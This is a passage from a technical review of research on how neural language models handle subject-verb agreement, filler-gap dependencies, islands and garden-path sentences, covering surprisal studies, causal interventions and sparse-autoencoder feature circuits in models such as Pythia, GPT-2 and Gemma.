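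Yao and colleagues used two tests to find the components responsible. In one, they replaced a component's activity with its average and measured how much of the preference for the right verb disappeared. In the other, they used activation patching between the two sentences of a pair and measured how far the preference moved towards the other sentence's verb. For example, if the preference is 3 for "key" and −3 for "keys", patching that brings it to 0 scores 50%.

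Pythia-1B's mechanism for agreement kept changing after its behaviour had settled. Two attention heads carried grammatical number early in training, and a different one carried it later. The set of neurons needed to reach 50% on both tests generally shrank, though not steadily: it had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. By the end, 18 of the model's roughly 131,000 neurons of this type, together with one head, accounted for most of the agreement signal. This circuit also worked in other sentence types and in ordinary Wikipedia text. Two versions of a model can therefore score about the same on an agreement test while using different components.

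### Comparing the errors with people's

Most earlier comparisons of transformers with agreement attraction in humans used a single sentence type, and often a single model. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) compared eleven left-to-right transformers with the reading times from Wagers and colleagues' experiments. The sentences varied in whether the subject and the attractor were singular or plural, and in whether the verb agreed with the subject.

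The models were broadly similar to people on sentences with prepositional phrases. On average, "were" was 2.4 bits less surprising in "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were" than in the same sentence with "poster", and all eleven models showed the effect. Nine also showed a weaker effect after plural subjects, which Wagers and colleagues did not find in readers. But two studies of speech production did find one, so the models may not really differ from people here.

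With relative clauses, the models no longer matched people. People showed the usual attraction effect only in "The marines who the officer want to promote", and no model reproduced this pattern. The models also disagreed with each other. In ten of them, "want" had lower surprisal in "The marine who the officers want to promote" than when "marine" was plural. The verb agrees with its subject here, so the attractor "marine" should make it harder to process if it has any effect.

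That last result may have little to do with agreement. Averaged across the models, a singular "marine" after "officers" made "want" and "wants" less surprising by similar amounts, so the preference between them hardly changed. After the singular "officer", a plural "marines" reduced the advantage of the correct verb by about 1 bit. The average model's preference between verb forms therefore showed attraction after singular subjects and little after plural ones, as people's does. Surprisal still failed to predict the reading times, but given this pattern, that failure is weaker evidence that the models handle number differently from people.

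Turk and Neu tested a more specific prediction of cue-based retrieval. Many languages use one form for two grammatical roles. In German, "die" can introduce a plural subject or object, but "den" before a plural noun marks the dative case, so the noun cannot be a subject. People make more agreement errors after attractors with "die", which look more like subjects. Turk and Neu measured how much a plural attractor reduced the surprisal of a wrong plural verb, using a GPT-2-style model for each language.

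| Language | Reduction with ambiguous forms | Reduction with unambiguous forms | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.01 | 0.54 | More with ambiguous forms |
| German | 0.60 | 0.66 | More with ambiguous forms |
| Russian | 0.54 | 0.04 | More with ambiguous forms |
| Turkish | 0.59 | 0.69 | No clear difference |

Turk and Neu conclude that the models match people in English, German and Turkish, and partly in Russian, but their table supports a weaker conclusion. The German model shows almost no difference where people show one, and the Turkish estimates are too uncertain to establish that there is none. In English, the ambiguous attractor ("gardens" in "the statue in the elves' gardens") is closer to the verb than the unambiguous one ("elves'"), so a nearest-noun rule could also explain the result.

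The Russian results are more informative. The word "večerinki" can mean "parties" as a subject, but after a preposition meaning "for" it can only be the singular "party". People make more agreement errors after this singular form than after the true plural, apparently because it looks like a plural subject. The model did not show a similar pattern. It may have used the preposition to identify the word as singular, in which case the word's appearance affected it less than it affected people.

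### Structure or shortcut?

Attraction errors could come from using structure imperfectly, as people do, or from a shallow rule that usually gives the right answer. Shallow cues clearly have some influence. *How much complexity does an RNN architecture need to learn syntax-sensitive dependencies?* (2020) found that recurrent networks became more accurate as more nouns with the subject's number came before the verb, even when the number of attractors and the distance stayed the same. A system that used only the subject would not benefit from those extra nouns. Studdiford and Misra note in their work on invented nouns that both people and models generally make more errors as the number of attractors grows.

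But the simplest rules cannot explain the successes. The two sentences in each of Yao and colleagues' pairs have the same attractor, so a nearest-noun rule would get one sentence in every pair wrong and score 0%, whereas Pythia-1B scored 94.8%. A first-noun rule would pass that test but fail on "The friend that the lawyers like", where GPT-2 strongly preferred the correct verb. More complicated combinations of shallow rules might still explain the successes, but they would also have to account for the number units and the attention heads that carry the subject's number.

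The best evidence about the errors comes from the English LSTM. Besides the two number units, it has at least ten units that switch to the number of each new noun. Lakretz and colleagues found that the two number units almost always held the right number even when the network predicted the wrong verb, and they suggest that the other units had interfered. If so, both readings are partly right, because the network tracks the subject but also follows a shallow cue, and errors occur when the cue outweighs the subject's number. In cue-based retrieval, by contrast, errors occur when the reader retrieves the wrong noun.

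Language models and people can make similar agreement errors through different mechanisms. Von der Malsburg and Padó point out that training text contains human agreement errors, which a model may have learned to imitate. For transformers, a more direct test would examine the attention head that carries number in sentences where the model chooses the wrong verb. The error resembles faulty retrieval if the head attends to the attractor, and resembles the LSTM's errors if the head delivers the subject's number but other components override it.

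## Questions, relative clauses and the gaps they leave

In "I know what the lion ate", "what" comes at the front of its clause, but readers interpret it as the object of "ate". Linguists call the displaced phrase a filler and the empty object position a gap, marked here with a line, as in "I know what the lion ate ___". Readers have to link the filler to this empty position, whereas agreement links two words that are both present in the sentence. The cleft "It was the gazelle that the lion ate ___" has the same gap, with "the gazelle" as its filler. Relative clauses such as "the gazelle that the lion ate ___" also have one.

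Readers start looking for the gap as soon as they meet a filler. Stowe found in 1986 that people slow down when they find a noun where they expected a gap.

A filler can be several clauses away from its gap, as in "I know what the guide said his friend saw the lion eat ___". But a phrase cannot move out of certain structures, however short the distance. Ross described these structures in 1967 and called them islands. A relative clause is an island, so English speakers reject "I know what Mary bought the bag that carried ___", even though "Mary bought the bag that carried some cheese" is grammatical.

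Islands matter to the debate about innate grammar because it is hard to see how children learn them. The list of islands looks arbitrary, it is similar across many languages, and adults rarely tell children that a question is impossible. Many linguists conclude that children are born with constraints that rule out such questions. This argument from the poverty of the stimulus holds that speakers know more than their input could have taught them. Others think general learning abilities are enough. A language model has no obvious built-in grammar, so if it learns islands from a realistic amount of text, the text must contain enough evidence. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be a poor learner.

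### Crossing fillers with gaps

Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, tested for the link between fillers and gaps with a two-by-two design. Each item had a version with both a filler and a gap, a version with neither, and two ungrammatical versions with only one of them. They used verbs that need an object, such as "devoured", rather than verbs like "ate", because "I know that the lion ate" is a complete sentence without one. The surprisals below, for the phrase "at sunrise", are invented.

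| | Object present: "devoured a gazelle at sunrise" | Gap: "devoured at sunrise" |
|---|---|---|
| I know that the lion… | 6 bits | 12 bits |
| I know what the lion… | 7 bits | 9 bits |

The measure is the effect of the filler when there is an object, minus its effect when there is a gap:

Interaction = [S(what, object) − S(that, object)] − [S(what, gap) − S(that, gap)]

The interaction here is (7 − 6) − (9 − 12) = 4 bits. A positive interaction is evidence that the model links fillers to gaps, and an interaction of zero means it treats them as unrelated.

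Wilcox and colleagues tested Gulordava's English LSTM and a much larger one from Google. Both showed the interaction for gaps in subject position, in object position and after a preposition. Adding up to 12 words between the filler and the gap barely reduced it. The interaction shrank when the filler already had a gap earlier in the sentence, as in "I know what ___ devoured ___ at sunrise". A model that only counts five-word sequences showed no interaction.

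Inside an island, a filler should make no difference to a gap, so the interaction should be zero. But Wilcox and colleagues counted an island as learned if the interaction was significantly smaller than in a comparable sentence without an island. A model could meet that criterion just by losing track of the filler in complicated sentences, and Chowdhury and Zamparelli argued in 2018 that networks were responding to complexity rather than to islands.

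Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019), in *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?*, answered this by sending a different expectation through the same structures. "The actress" makes "her" more likely than "his" later in the sentence. This preference was just as strong in "The actress said whether they insulted her friends" as in the version without "whether", although "whether" creates an island. The preference survived in all six island types where they could test it, so the models had not lost track of everything that came before. They also tested three new islands, which brought the total to seven:

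| Island | Example | Google LSTM | Gulordava's LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Whether" clause | I know who Alex said whether your friend insulted ___ | Learned | Learned |
| Adverbial clause | I know what the patron got mad after the librarian placed ___ | Learned | Learned |
| Relative clause | I know what the actress bought the painting that depicted ___ | Learned | Learned |
| Half of an "and" phrase | I know what the man bought the painting and ___ | Partly | Learned |
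| Modifier of a noun | I know what color you bought ___ car | Learned | Learned |
| Phrase inside a subject | I know who the painting by ___ fetched a high price | Not learned | Learned |
| Clause as subject | I know who for the seniors to defeat ___ will be trivial | Not learned | Not learned |

Gulordava's model probably did not learn the subject island constraint. In the 2018 study, it also reduced its expectation of a gap in "I know who the family bought the painting by ___", where the gap is acceptable. It seems to have treated phrases like "the painting by ___" as islands in any position.

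In *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2022) also tested GPT-2 and GPT-3. They reported the two halves of the filler-gap interaction separately, as *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) had done, because one half alone can produce a large total. The halves are not equally strict, because a gap without a filler is immediately ungrammatical, while a filler that has not yet met its gap can still find one later, as when "I know what the lion devoured a gazelle" continues with "with ___".

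In all four neural models, the filler had a smaller effect inside adverbial and relative clauses than outside them. In adverbial clauses, the filler had no significant effect on the gap in GPT-2 and the two LSTMs, but it did in GPT-3, which had by far the most training text. *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* concludes that these results count against the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument about fillers and gaps.

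### One filler, two gaps

Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, reply that the tests were too easy. Some gaps inside islands become acceptable when the sentence has a second gap elsewhere. In "I know who John's talking to ___ is going to annoy ___ soon", the first gap, called a parasitic gap, is inside a subject and is acceptable because of the second. Similarly, "I know who John met ___ recently and is going to annoy ___ soon" is acceptable because both halves of the "and" phrase have a gap, a pattern called across-the-board movement. Filling the second gap with "you" should make either sentence ungrammatical.

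Lan and colleagues generated thousands of such sentences and tested seven models. The smallest was trained on about as much language as a child hears in ten months, and the largest on about 36,500 years' worth. The direct test checked whether a model assigned "soon" a higher probability than "you" after "annoy". GPT-3 did best, scoring 40.9% on parasitic gaps and 71.6% on across-the-board movement. No other model exceeded 18.1% on parasitic gaps or 30.1% on across-the-board movement.

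The direct test may underestimate the models, because "you" is a very common word after "annoy". Lan and colleagues therefore also used a relative test, which checks only whether the preference for "soon" is stronger with the filler than without it. GPT-3 and the similar GPT-J now scored well, but GPT-2 stayed below 80%, and the models trained on a child-sized amount of data did much worse.

Lan and colleagues added 200 example sentences to the Wikipedia text on which they had trained one of the transformers, then trained it again to find out whether the data or the learner had caused the failure. The new examples had a simpler structure than the test sentences.

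| Test | Original text | With added examples |
|---|---|---|
| Across-the-board, direct | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Across-the-board, relative | 56.7% | 97.2% |
| Parasitic gaps, direct | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gaps, relative | 14.4% | 65.5% |

They tentatively conclude that ordinary text contains too little evidence for these patterns, which supports the argument for innate knowledge. The experiment shows that this transformer could learn more from richer data, but not that every learner without innate grammar would need the extra examples. It also rests on a single training run.

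The 14.4% is also too far below 50% to come from guessing. The filler usually made the second gap less likely. A model that had learned to pair each filler with just one gap, as the LSTMs did in 2018, would not predict a second. The comparison sentences may also be less clearly wrong than the test assumes. "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon" becomes grammatical if "who" is added after "and", so a model could reasonably give "you" a fairly high probability.

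### Does one construction help with another?

Many theories of grammar hold that questions, relative clauses and clefts share one underlying mechanism. A learner with such a mechanism could apply what it learns from common constructions to rare ones. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (Howitt, Nair and colleagues, 2024) tested for this kind of transfer by retraining Gulordava's LSTM with 864 extra sentences. Half were clefts such as "It is these snacks that Mary bought ___ today", and the rest were similar sentences without a gap, such as "It is apparent that Mary bought cheese today".

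Before extra training on clefts, the LSTM linked fillers to gaps in embedded questions, clefts and sentences like "These snacks are tough to buy ___ here". It failed both before and after that training on topicalisation, which moves a phrase to the front for emphasis, as in "These snacks, Mary bought ___ today". The training improved its treatment of islands in clefts, but in the "tough" sentences it stopped distinguishing gaps inside islands from gaps outside them. In a second experiment, the network learned only half the pattern for topicalisation even after training on extra examples of it. It learned that a gap needs a filler, but still assigned lower surprisal to an unnecessary object after a filler than without one.

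Howitt and colleagues conclude that the network learns each construction separately, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The LSTM already handled simple clefts, so it had little to learn about fillers and gaps from more of them, and 864 sentences are few compared with the roughly three million in its training text. The second experiment could hardly show transfer, since the network never fully learned the construction it was supposed to transfer from. The results give no sign of a shared mechanism in this LSTM, but one could exist even if retraining on one construction doesn't improve the others.

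### Moving a gap from one sentence to another

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) looked in the model's hidden states for a mechanism shared across these constructions. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in those states that encodes whether a filler is present.

The method starts with a pair of sentences. The source, "I know who the man liked", has a filler, so a full stop can follow. The base, "I know that the man liked", has none and needs an object such as "him". The researchers run both through the model and record the hidden states at the same layer and the corresponding word, s for the source and b for the base. They then replace the base state with

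b + (s·a − b·a)a

The vector a has length 1 and represents the direction. The product s·a measures how far the source state extends along that direction, and b·a does the same for the base state. The formula replaces the base state's value along a with the source's, without changing anything at right angles to a.

In two dimensions, let b = (2, 1), s = (9, 2) and a = (0.6, 0.8). Then b·a = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and s·a = 5.4 + 1.6 = 7. The difference is 5, so the new state is (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5). Its value along a is 3 + 4 = 7, the same as the source's, but the two states differ.

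The direction a is learned during training, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. The model processes the rest of the base sentence from the altered state, and the procedure adjusts a to make the source's continuation (the full stop) more probable. The researchers repeat this for every layer and for each word from the filler onwards, then test each direction on new sentences.

The score is the logarithm of the factor by which the intervention changes the odds between the two continuations. If "him" is 8 times as likely as the full stop before the intervention, and the full stop is 4 times as likely as "him" afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of 32, and the score is about 3.5 with natural logarithms.

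Boguraev and colleagues applied the method to seven constructions in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They also counted how often each construction occurred in 16,622 English sentences, combining the two kinds of embedded question into one count.

| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question, "know" | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked him | 308 |
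| Embedded question, "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | I wonder if the man liked him | 308 |
| Direct question | Who did the man like? | Did the man like him? | 82 |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked was… | The boy and the man liked him | 504 |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked the boy | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was… | That the man liked it… | 6 |
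| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked the boy | 6 |

The main test was whether a direction learned from the other constructions also worked on one left out of training. It did, and in the single-clause sentences the effect was significantly larger than in two control tasks at every word tested. The controls were subject–verb agreement and the choice between a full stop and an object after verbs such as "ran" and "liked". The larger models gave similar results.

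Transfer was stronger when the fillers in the training and test sentences matched in animacy (both "who" or both "what"). Standard accounts of gaps don't give animacy this role, so the direction seems to encode more than the fact that a filler still needs a gap. But transfer between mismatched sentences was still stronger than in the controls, so the shared representation is general but not fully abstract. This also fits an earlier priming study by Prasad and colleagues, which found that models group relative clauses by type.

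Directions learned from the other constructions worked less well on embedded questions and relative clauses. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that these two are common enough for the model to develop separate mechanisms for them, while it reuses mechanisms from common constructions for rarer ones. Pseudo-clefts fit this account, since they are rare and received a lot of transfer. Topicalisation is just as rare but received little transfer, and relative clauses are the most common but transferred little to other constructions. The researchers attribute both exceptions to grammatical differences. That is reasonable, but with so few constructions, such an explanation is easy to find after seeing the results.

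Transfer between sentences of different lengths was limited. Directions learned from single clauses also worked at the start of "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", before any word signals a second clause. The effect dropped at "said", then gradually recovered and was above chance again at "liked". A model may represent a filler differently while no gap is close. The drop does not mean that the model loses the filler, because the models in the surprisal experiments could link a filler to a gap several clauses away.

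### When the mechanism appears

The Pythia models were trained on far more words than any child hears. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) applied the same method to a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained on text chosen to resemble the language English-speaking children encounter up to about age 12. They tested 19 saved versions from different points in training, using direct questions and topicalisation.

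The score was about 0.8 after 1 million tokens, about 3 after 10 million, and above 8 only after roughly 50 million. At 100 million tokens, it depended on which construction supplied the direction:

| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

The model had learned something common to questions and topicalisation, along with something specific to each. Desai and Nair had predicted that questions, the more frequent construction, would help the model with topicalisation but not the reverse. Instead, transfer was stronger from topicalisation to questions, although the difference disappeared with further training. This is a problem for the idea that models learn rare constructions simply by reusing what they learn from common ones.

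Children show sensitivity to fillers and gaps at around 18 months, long before they have heard 50 million words. Desai and Nair conclude that children need some built-in knowledge specific to language. Their results show that this model learns more slowly than children, but that could instead be because children also have tone of voice, their surroundings and people to talk to, while the model had only text. The two measures also aren't equivalent, since a young child can show sensitivity in an experiment without having the equivalent of a score of 8.

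### Finding a mechanism or making one

The search trains its direction to produce the predicted answer, so it may succeed through a pathway that the model does not normally use, as it did with the pathways that Liu and Chen planted.

The left-out constructions provide the best evidence against this objection. A direction that exploited some peculiarity of questions should not also work on clefts, which were not used in the search. The verb control also rules out a direction that merely makes full stops more likely. A full stop is likely after "ran" and unlikely after "liked", so such a direction would have transferred to that task as well. This control is informative only at the verb, because before it the paired sentences differ only in words that do not affect the ending, such as "some" and "that", and no direction could have scored well there. The agreement control shows that the direction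 does not encode grammatical number.

Desai and Nair found almost nothing when they ran the same search on an early version of their model, trained on 1 million tokens, so the search does not produce the effect in every network of that design. But a network with so little training may also lack the side pathways that a misleading intervention would rely on.

None of these checks rules out the problem that Grant and colleagues described. The formula combines one value from the source with everything else from the base, so it may produce a state that the model would never reach by itself. Different constructions could also share a side pathway. The evidence is therefore strong that the constructions share a direction that can control whether the model predicts a gap, but weaker that the model relies on this direction when it reads ordinary text. Removing the direction from ordinary questions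 and clefts would test this. If the model relies on the direction, its preference for a gap should disappear.

Desai and Nair leave another test, using islands, to future work. If the direction is part of a mechanism that respects sentence structure, transferring a filler into a base sentence should make a gap more likely in an ordinary clause but not inside an island.

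## Garden-path sentences: which readings the model represents

In "When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm", the words up to "lamb" fit two analyses. The girl may have attacked the lamb, or "the lamb" may be the subject of a new clause. Most readers choose the first analysis and run into trouble at "remained", which rules it out. Psycholinguists have mostly studied three types of garden path, and Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) illustrate all of them with the same ending in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*

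| Type | Sentence | First analysis | Correct analysis | Ambiguity disappears with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP/Z | When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm | "The lamb" is the object of "attacked" | "Attacked" has no object | a comma after "attacked" |
| NP/S | The girl found the lamb remained calm | "The lamb" is the object of "found" | "The lamb" is the subject of an embedded clause | "that" after "found" |
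| MV/RR | The girl fed the lamb remained calm | The girl gave food to the lamb | Somebody fed the lamb to the girl | "who was" before "fed" |

NP stands for noun phrase, Z for a zero (missing) object, S for an embedded sentence, MV for main verb and RR for reduced relative clause, which lacks words such as "who was". "The horse raced past the barn fell" is an MV/RR sentence. Its structure is not hard in itself. *A Computational Model of Syntactic Processing* points out that "The horse ridden past the barn collapsed" has the same structure but causes no difficulty, because "ridden" cannot be the main verb.

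### One analysis or several

Psycholinguists have used garden-path sentences for decades to study how many analyses a reader holds at once. On serial accounts, readers build only one, perhaps because their memory is limited, while on parallel accounts they keep several and rank them. Jurafsky proposed a compromise in 1996, in which readers keep several analyses but drop the least probable ones.

A related dispute is whether readers who reach "remained" repair only the part of their analysis that went wrong or reanalyse the sentence from its words.

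Reading times do not easily distinguish serial from parallel accounts. A serial reader who has chosen the wrong analysis will slow down at "remained", and so will a parallel reader who has given the right one little weight. Surprisal has the same limitation. Timkey and colleagues showed this with recurrent neural network grammars, which build explicit parse trees as they predict words, so the experimenter can set how many parses they keep. Garden-path effects on surprisal were larger when the models kept only parses with the wrong analysis than when they always kept the right one as well, but even the largest effects fell far short of the human slowdown.

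A good language model is likely to keep several analyses of a sentence in parallel, because the best prediction of the next word is an average over all of them, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that after "When the girl attacked the lamb" the object analysis has a probability of 0.9 and the correct one 0.1, and that "remained" has a probability of 0 under the first and 0.05 under the second. The average is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, a surprisal of about 7.6 bits. A model that dropped the correct analysis would give "remained" a probability of 0, and the word's surprisal, which is also the model's training error on it, would be infinite. However, an ordinary network has no list of parses that researchers can inspect.

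### Syntactic state in four networks

Researchers had to establish that a network represents any analysis of a sentence before they could ask how many it represents. In 2019, Futrell and colleagues tested this with garden-path sentences on the same four networks as in their "as" experiment: two LSTMs trained on large corpora, a small LSTM, and a recurrent neural network grammar trained on the same text as the small LSTM, along with parse trees of that text. If a word is surprising to a network only because of the structure of the preceding words, the network must have kept some record of that structure, which Futrell and colleagues call a syntactic state.

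The test of main-verb/reduced-relative (MV/RR) ambiguity uses 29 items such as "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet". The design is the same as for "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". Adding "who was" before "brought" should make "tripped" less surprising, but it should make little difference when the unambiguous "given" replaces "brought".

The NP/Z test used 32 items such as "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle", with and without a comma after "scratched". Other versions replaced "scratched" with "struggled", which cannot take an object. A network that has learned this should not parse "the vet" as the object of "struggled", even without the comma.

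| Network | Training text | Extra surprisal without "who was" | Smaller MV/RR effect after "given" | Smaller NP/Z effect after "struggled" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest LSTM | about 800 million tokens | 1.9 bits | Yes | Yes |
| Wikipedia LSTM | about 90 million tokens | 3.6 bits | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network grammar | about 1 million tokens, with parse trees | 2.8 bits | Yes | No |
| Small LSTM | about 1 million tokens | 0.3 bits | No | No |

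The small LSTM was trained on the same words as the neural network grammar, so the difference between 0.3 and 2.8 bits must come from the parse trees and the architecture that uses them. The small LSTM has the same basic design as the large LSTMs, so a recurrent architecture alone does not produce a strong garden-path effect. The network apparently has to learn the relevant structure, either from parse trees or from a lot of text. The large LSTMs also have more units, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of text.

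The results for "struggled" show that a basic garden-path effect is not enough evidence that a model has mistaken a noun for the verb's object. All four networks assigned "took off" higher surprisal without the comma. In the neural network grammar and the small LSTM, this effect was not significantly smaller after "struggled", so they may have been responding to the missing comma rather than to a mistaken object. The large LSTMs used the verb, but imperfectly. They and the neural network grammar still showed a garden-path effect after "given", as if its form were only weak evidence that a relative clause had begun.

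Another experiment used a longer ambiguous phrase, as in "As the author wrote the book describing Babylon in ancient times grew". The garden-path effect shrank in the Wikipedia LSTM and was no longer significant in the small LSTM, while the other two networks showed no significant change. But people have more difficulty the longer they have held the wrong analysis. The Wikipedia LSTM and the small LSTM seem to have gradually lost that analysis instead of strengthening it.

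### From hidden states to features

A garden-path effect shows which analysis a model favoured, but not whether the model also represented the other. To find out, Hanna and Mueller (2024) examined the internals of two transformers in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*. Their method, which *Sparse Feature Circuits* had applied to agreement, has three steps.

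The first step breaks each hidden state into simpler parts. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. Bolukbasi and colleagues found one in BERT that responded to sentences about the meanings of songs, objects in containers and historical dates. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the state from that list:

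f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is the original state, f is the long list and x̂ is the reconstruction. The matrices W and offsets b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is called a feature, and its value is the feature's activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large total activation.

The penalty matters because the autoencoder can build the same state in many ways. Suppose the state is (3, 4), and three features stand for the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can use the first two with activations of 3 and 4, or the third alone with an activation of 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Training favours the second solution because its total activation is 5 rather than 7. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that without the penalty,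 the autoencoder could copy the entries of the state and leave the remaining features at zero. Researchers work out what a feature responds to by reading the passages that activate it most.

The second step measures how much each feature contributes to a prediction. The direct way is to set the feature to zero, run the model again and see how the prediction changes. With tens of thousands of features in each autoencoder, this takes too long, so researchers estimate the change from the feature's activation a and the slope of the prediction measure m:

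Effect ≈ a × (change in m per unit change in a)

If the feature's activation a is 3 and m rises by 0.02 per unit of activation, the feature contributes about 0.06. The slope may not be constant, so Hanna and Mueller averaged it over ten activations between zero and a.

The third step keeps only the features with large effects, along with the strongest connections between them. The result is a feature circuit, a partial diagram of how the model gets from the words to its prediction. Researchers test the circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking how much of the original behaviour remains.

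### Features for both readings

Hanna and Mueller studied Pythia-70m (70 million parameters) and Google's Gemma-2-2b (over two billion). They adapted 72 garden-path sentences, 24 of each type, and cut each off just before the disambiguating word. If the model predicts a comma after the fragment "After the politician signed the bill", this suggests that it represents "the bill" as an object. If it predicts "was", this suggests that it represents "the bill" as the subject of a new clause. For the other types, they used a full stop instead of the comma. They also made two unambiguous versions of each fragment by changing the verb, for example to "rejected", which needs an object, or "arrived", which cannot have one.

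Both models' preferences shifted as expected when the verb changed. With the ambiguous verb, both preferred the garden-path continuation for NP/Z but the correct one for NP/S. This fits the evidence that people find NP/S sentences easier.

In Pythia-70m, the circuit had 65 features for NP/Z and 155 for NP/S. Most were in the embeddings or the first two layers and detected single words. Features in the later layers often detected syntactic roles:

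| Feature responds to | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| Ends of subordinate clauses | Garden path in NP/Z if active at "bill", correct reading if active at "signed" |
| Subjects of embedded clauses | Correct reading in NP/S |
| Objects and nouns after prepositions | Garden path in both types |

Other features had no clear meaning, and some influenced the prediction without any obvious connection to syntax, such as a detector for the word "the", which is present under both readings. Hanna and Mueller treat such features as evidence that the model also uses irrelevant heuristics, but some of them may not affect the choice of reading at all. The measure compares the probabilities of a punctuation mark and "was", so any feature that makes "was" more likely in general will change it. The larger circuits in Gemma-2-2b, with 182 features for NP/Z and 179 for NP/S, showed a similar progression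 from words to syntax.

To test whether the syntactic features affect Pythia's predictions, Hanna and Mueller changed them. In NP/Z fragments, they raised the subject detectors to 2.0 at the final noun and set the object detectors to zero. They also changed the detectors for clause endings, to move the end of the clause from the noun to the verb. The model then gave "was" a higher probability than the full stop. In NP/S fragments, they made the opposite changes and switched off the detectors for verbs that introduce a clause, which made the full stop more likely than "was". Changing the same number of random features had almost no effect. The results held on about 15,900 sentences, which is strong evidence that the features generalise beyond the 48 NP/Z and NP/S sentences used to find them.

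These results call for some caution because the interventions may put the model in states it would not reach by itself, a problem that Grant and colleagues raised. The reading-specific features had average activations of 0.27 to 0.41 on the ambiguous fragments, so a value of 2.0 is at least about five times as high. In Gemma's NP/S fragments, the intervention raised the full stop's probability from 0.000005 to only 0.004 and lowered that of "was" to about one in a billion. The full stop became more likely than "was", but some other continuation was probably more likely than either.

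Without any intervention, an average of more than half the features for each reading were active in Pythia on the ambiguous fragments. At least some fragments must have activated features for both readings, because if each had activated features for only one, the two averages would add up to at most 100%. Hanna and Mueller conclude that the model represents both readings at once.

They also trained a probe to predict the grammatical relation between the verb and the final noun. It gave moderate probability to both readings in every layer except the last, where it performed poorly. This is weaker support because the probe usually gave some probability to both readings in the unambiguous versions too. The uncertainty may therefore come partly from the probe rather than the model.

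The feature evidence would also be stronger with the same baseline. If "After the politician rejected the bill" activated the subject detectors nearly as much as the ambiguous fragment did, their activity would be weak evidence that the model represents the ambiguity. A feature can also be active without affecting the prediction. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* reports that Pythia-70m marks plural nouns with more features than affect the verb. The interventions show that the groups of features they changed do affect the prediction. The results support a graded form of parallelism, in which information favouring each reading is present and affects the prediction. They do not show that the model contains two complete parses, or that it detects the conflict between them. Hanna and Mueller distinguish representing an ambiguity from recognising it.

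### Repair, reanalysis or neither

A left-to-right transformer cannot correct its earlier states. As Ding (2026) explains in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, the states at "the deer" in "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" stay the same after the model processes "ran". Any correction must happen in the states of later words.

Hanna and Mueller looked for repair and reanalysis by asking models questions about complete sentences. They defined repair as reusing the syntactic features computed earlier, and reanalysis as ignoring those features and starting again from simpler ones, such as word detectors. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", for instance, the correct answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no. Pythia-70m tended to give the same answer to every question, so they continued with Gemma-2-2b, which answered 83.3% of NP/S questions and 70.9% of NP/Z questions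 correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

The circuits for answering questions shared almost no features with those for predicting the next word. The overlap, measured as shared features divided by all features in either circuit, was 0% for NP/S and 0.2% for NP/Z. Changing the earlier subject and object detectors barely affected the answers. The most influential features in the question circuits mainly promoted "yes" or "no", and some responded to phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course". Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma neither repaired its first analysis nor built a new syntactic one.

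This conclusion is less secure than the one about parallel readings. Some of the difference comes from the task, because choosing between "yes" and "no" needs different output features from choosing between a comma and "was". The intervention is better evidence that the model did not reuse the earlier features. But we cannot tell from a question asked after the sentence what the model did when it reached "smiled", where a human reader would begin to repair or reanalyse.

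### What the circuits leave out

The circuits also capture only part of each model's behaviour. Hanna and Mueller measured this with a score called faithfulness:

Faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with no features) / (m with the full model − m with no features)

A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. If the preference is 2 in the full model, 0 with no features and 0.4 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.4 / 2 = 0.20.

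| Model | NP/S | NP/Z |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.20 | 3.48 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The score of 3.48 means that the circuit's preference was more than three times as strong as the model's, probably because the circuit omits many features that weaken that preference. A score close to 1 would require many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma. That is too many to label by hand, and automatic labelling tended to miss syntactic patterns.

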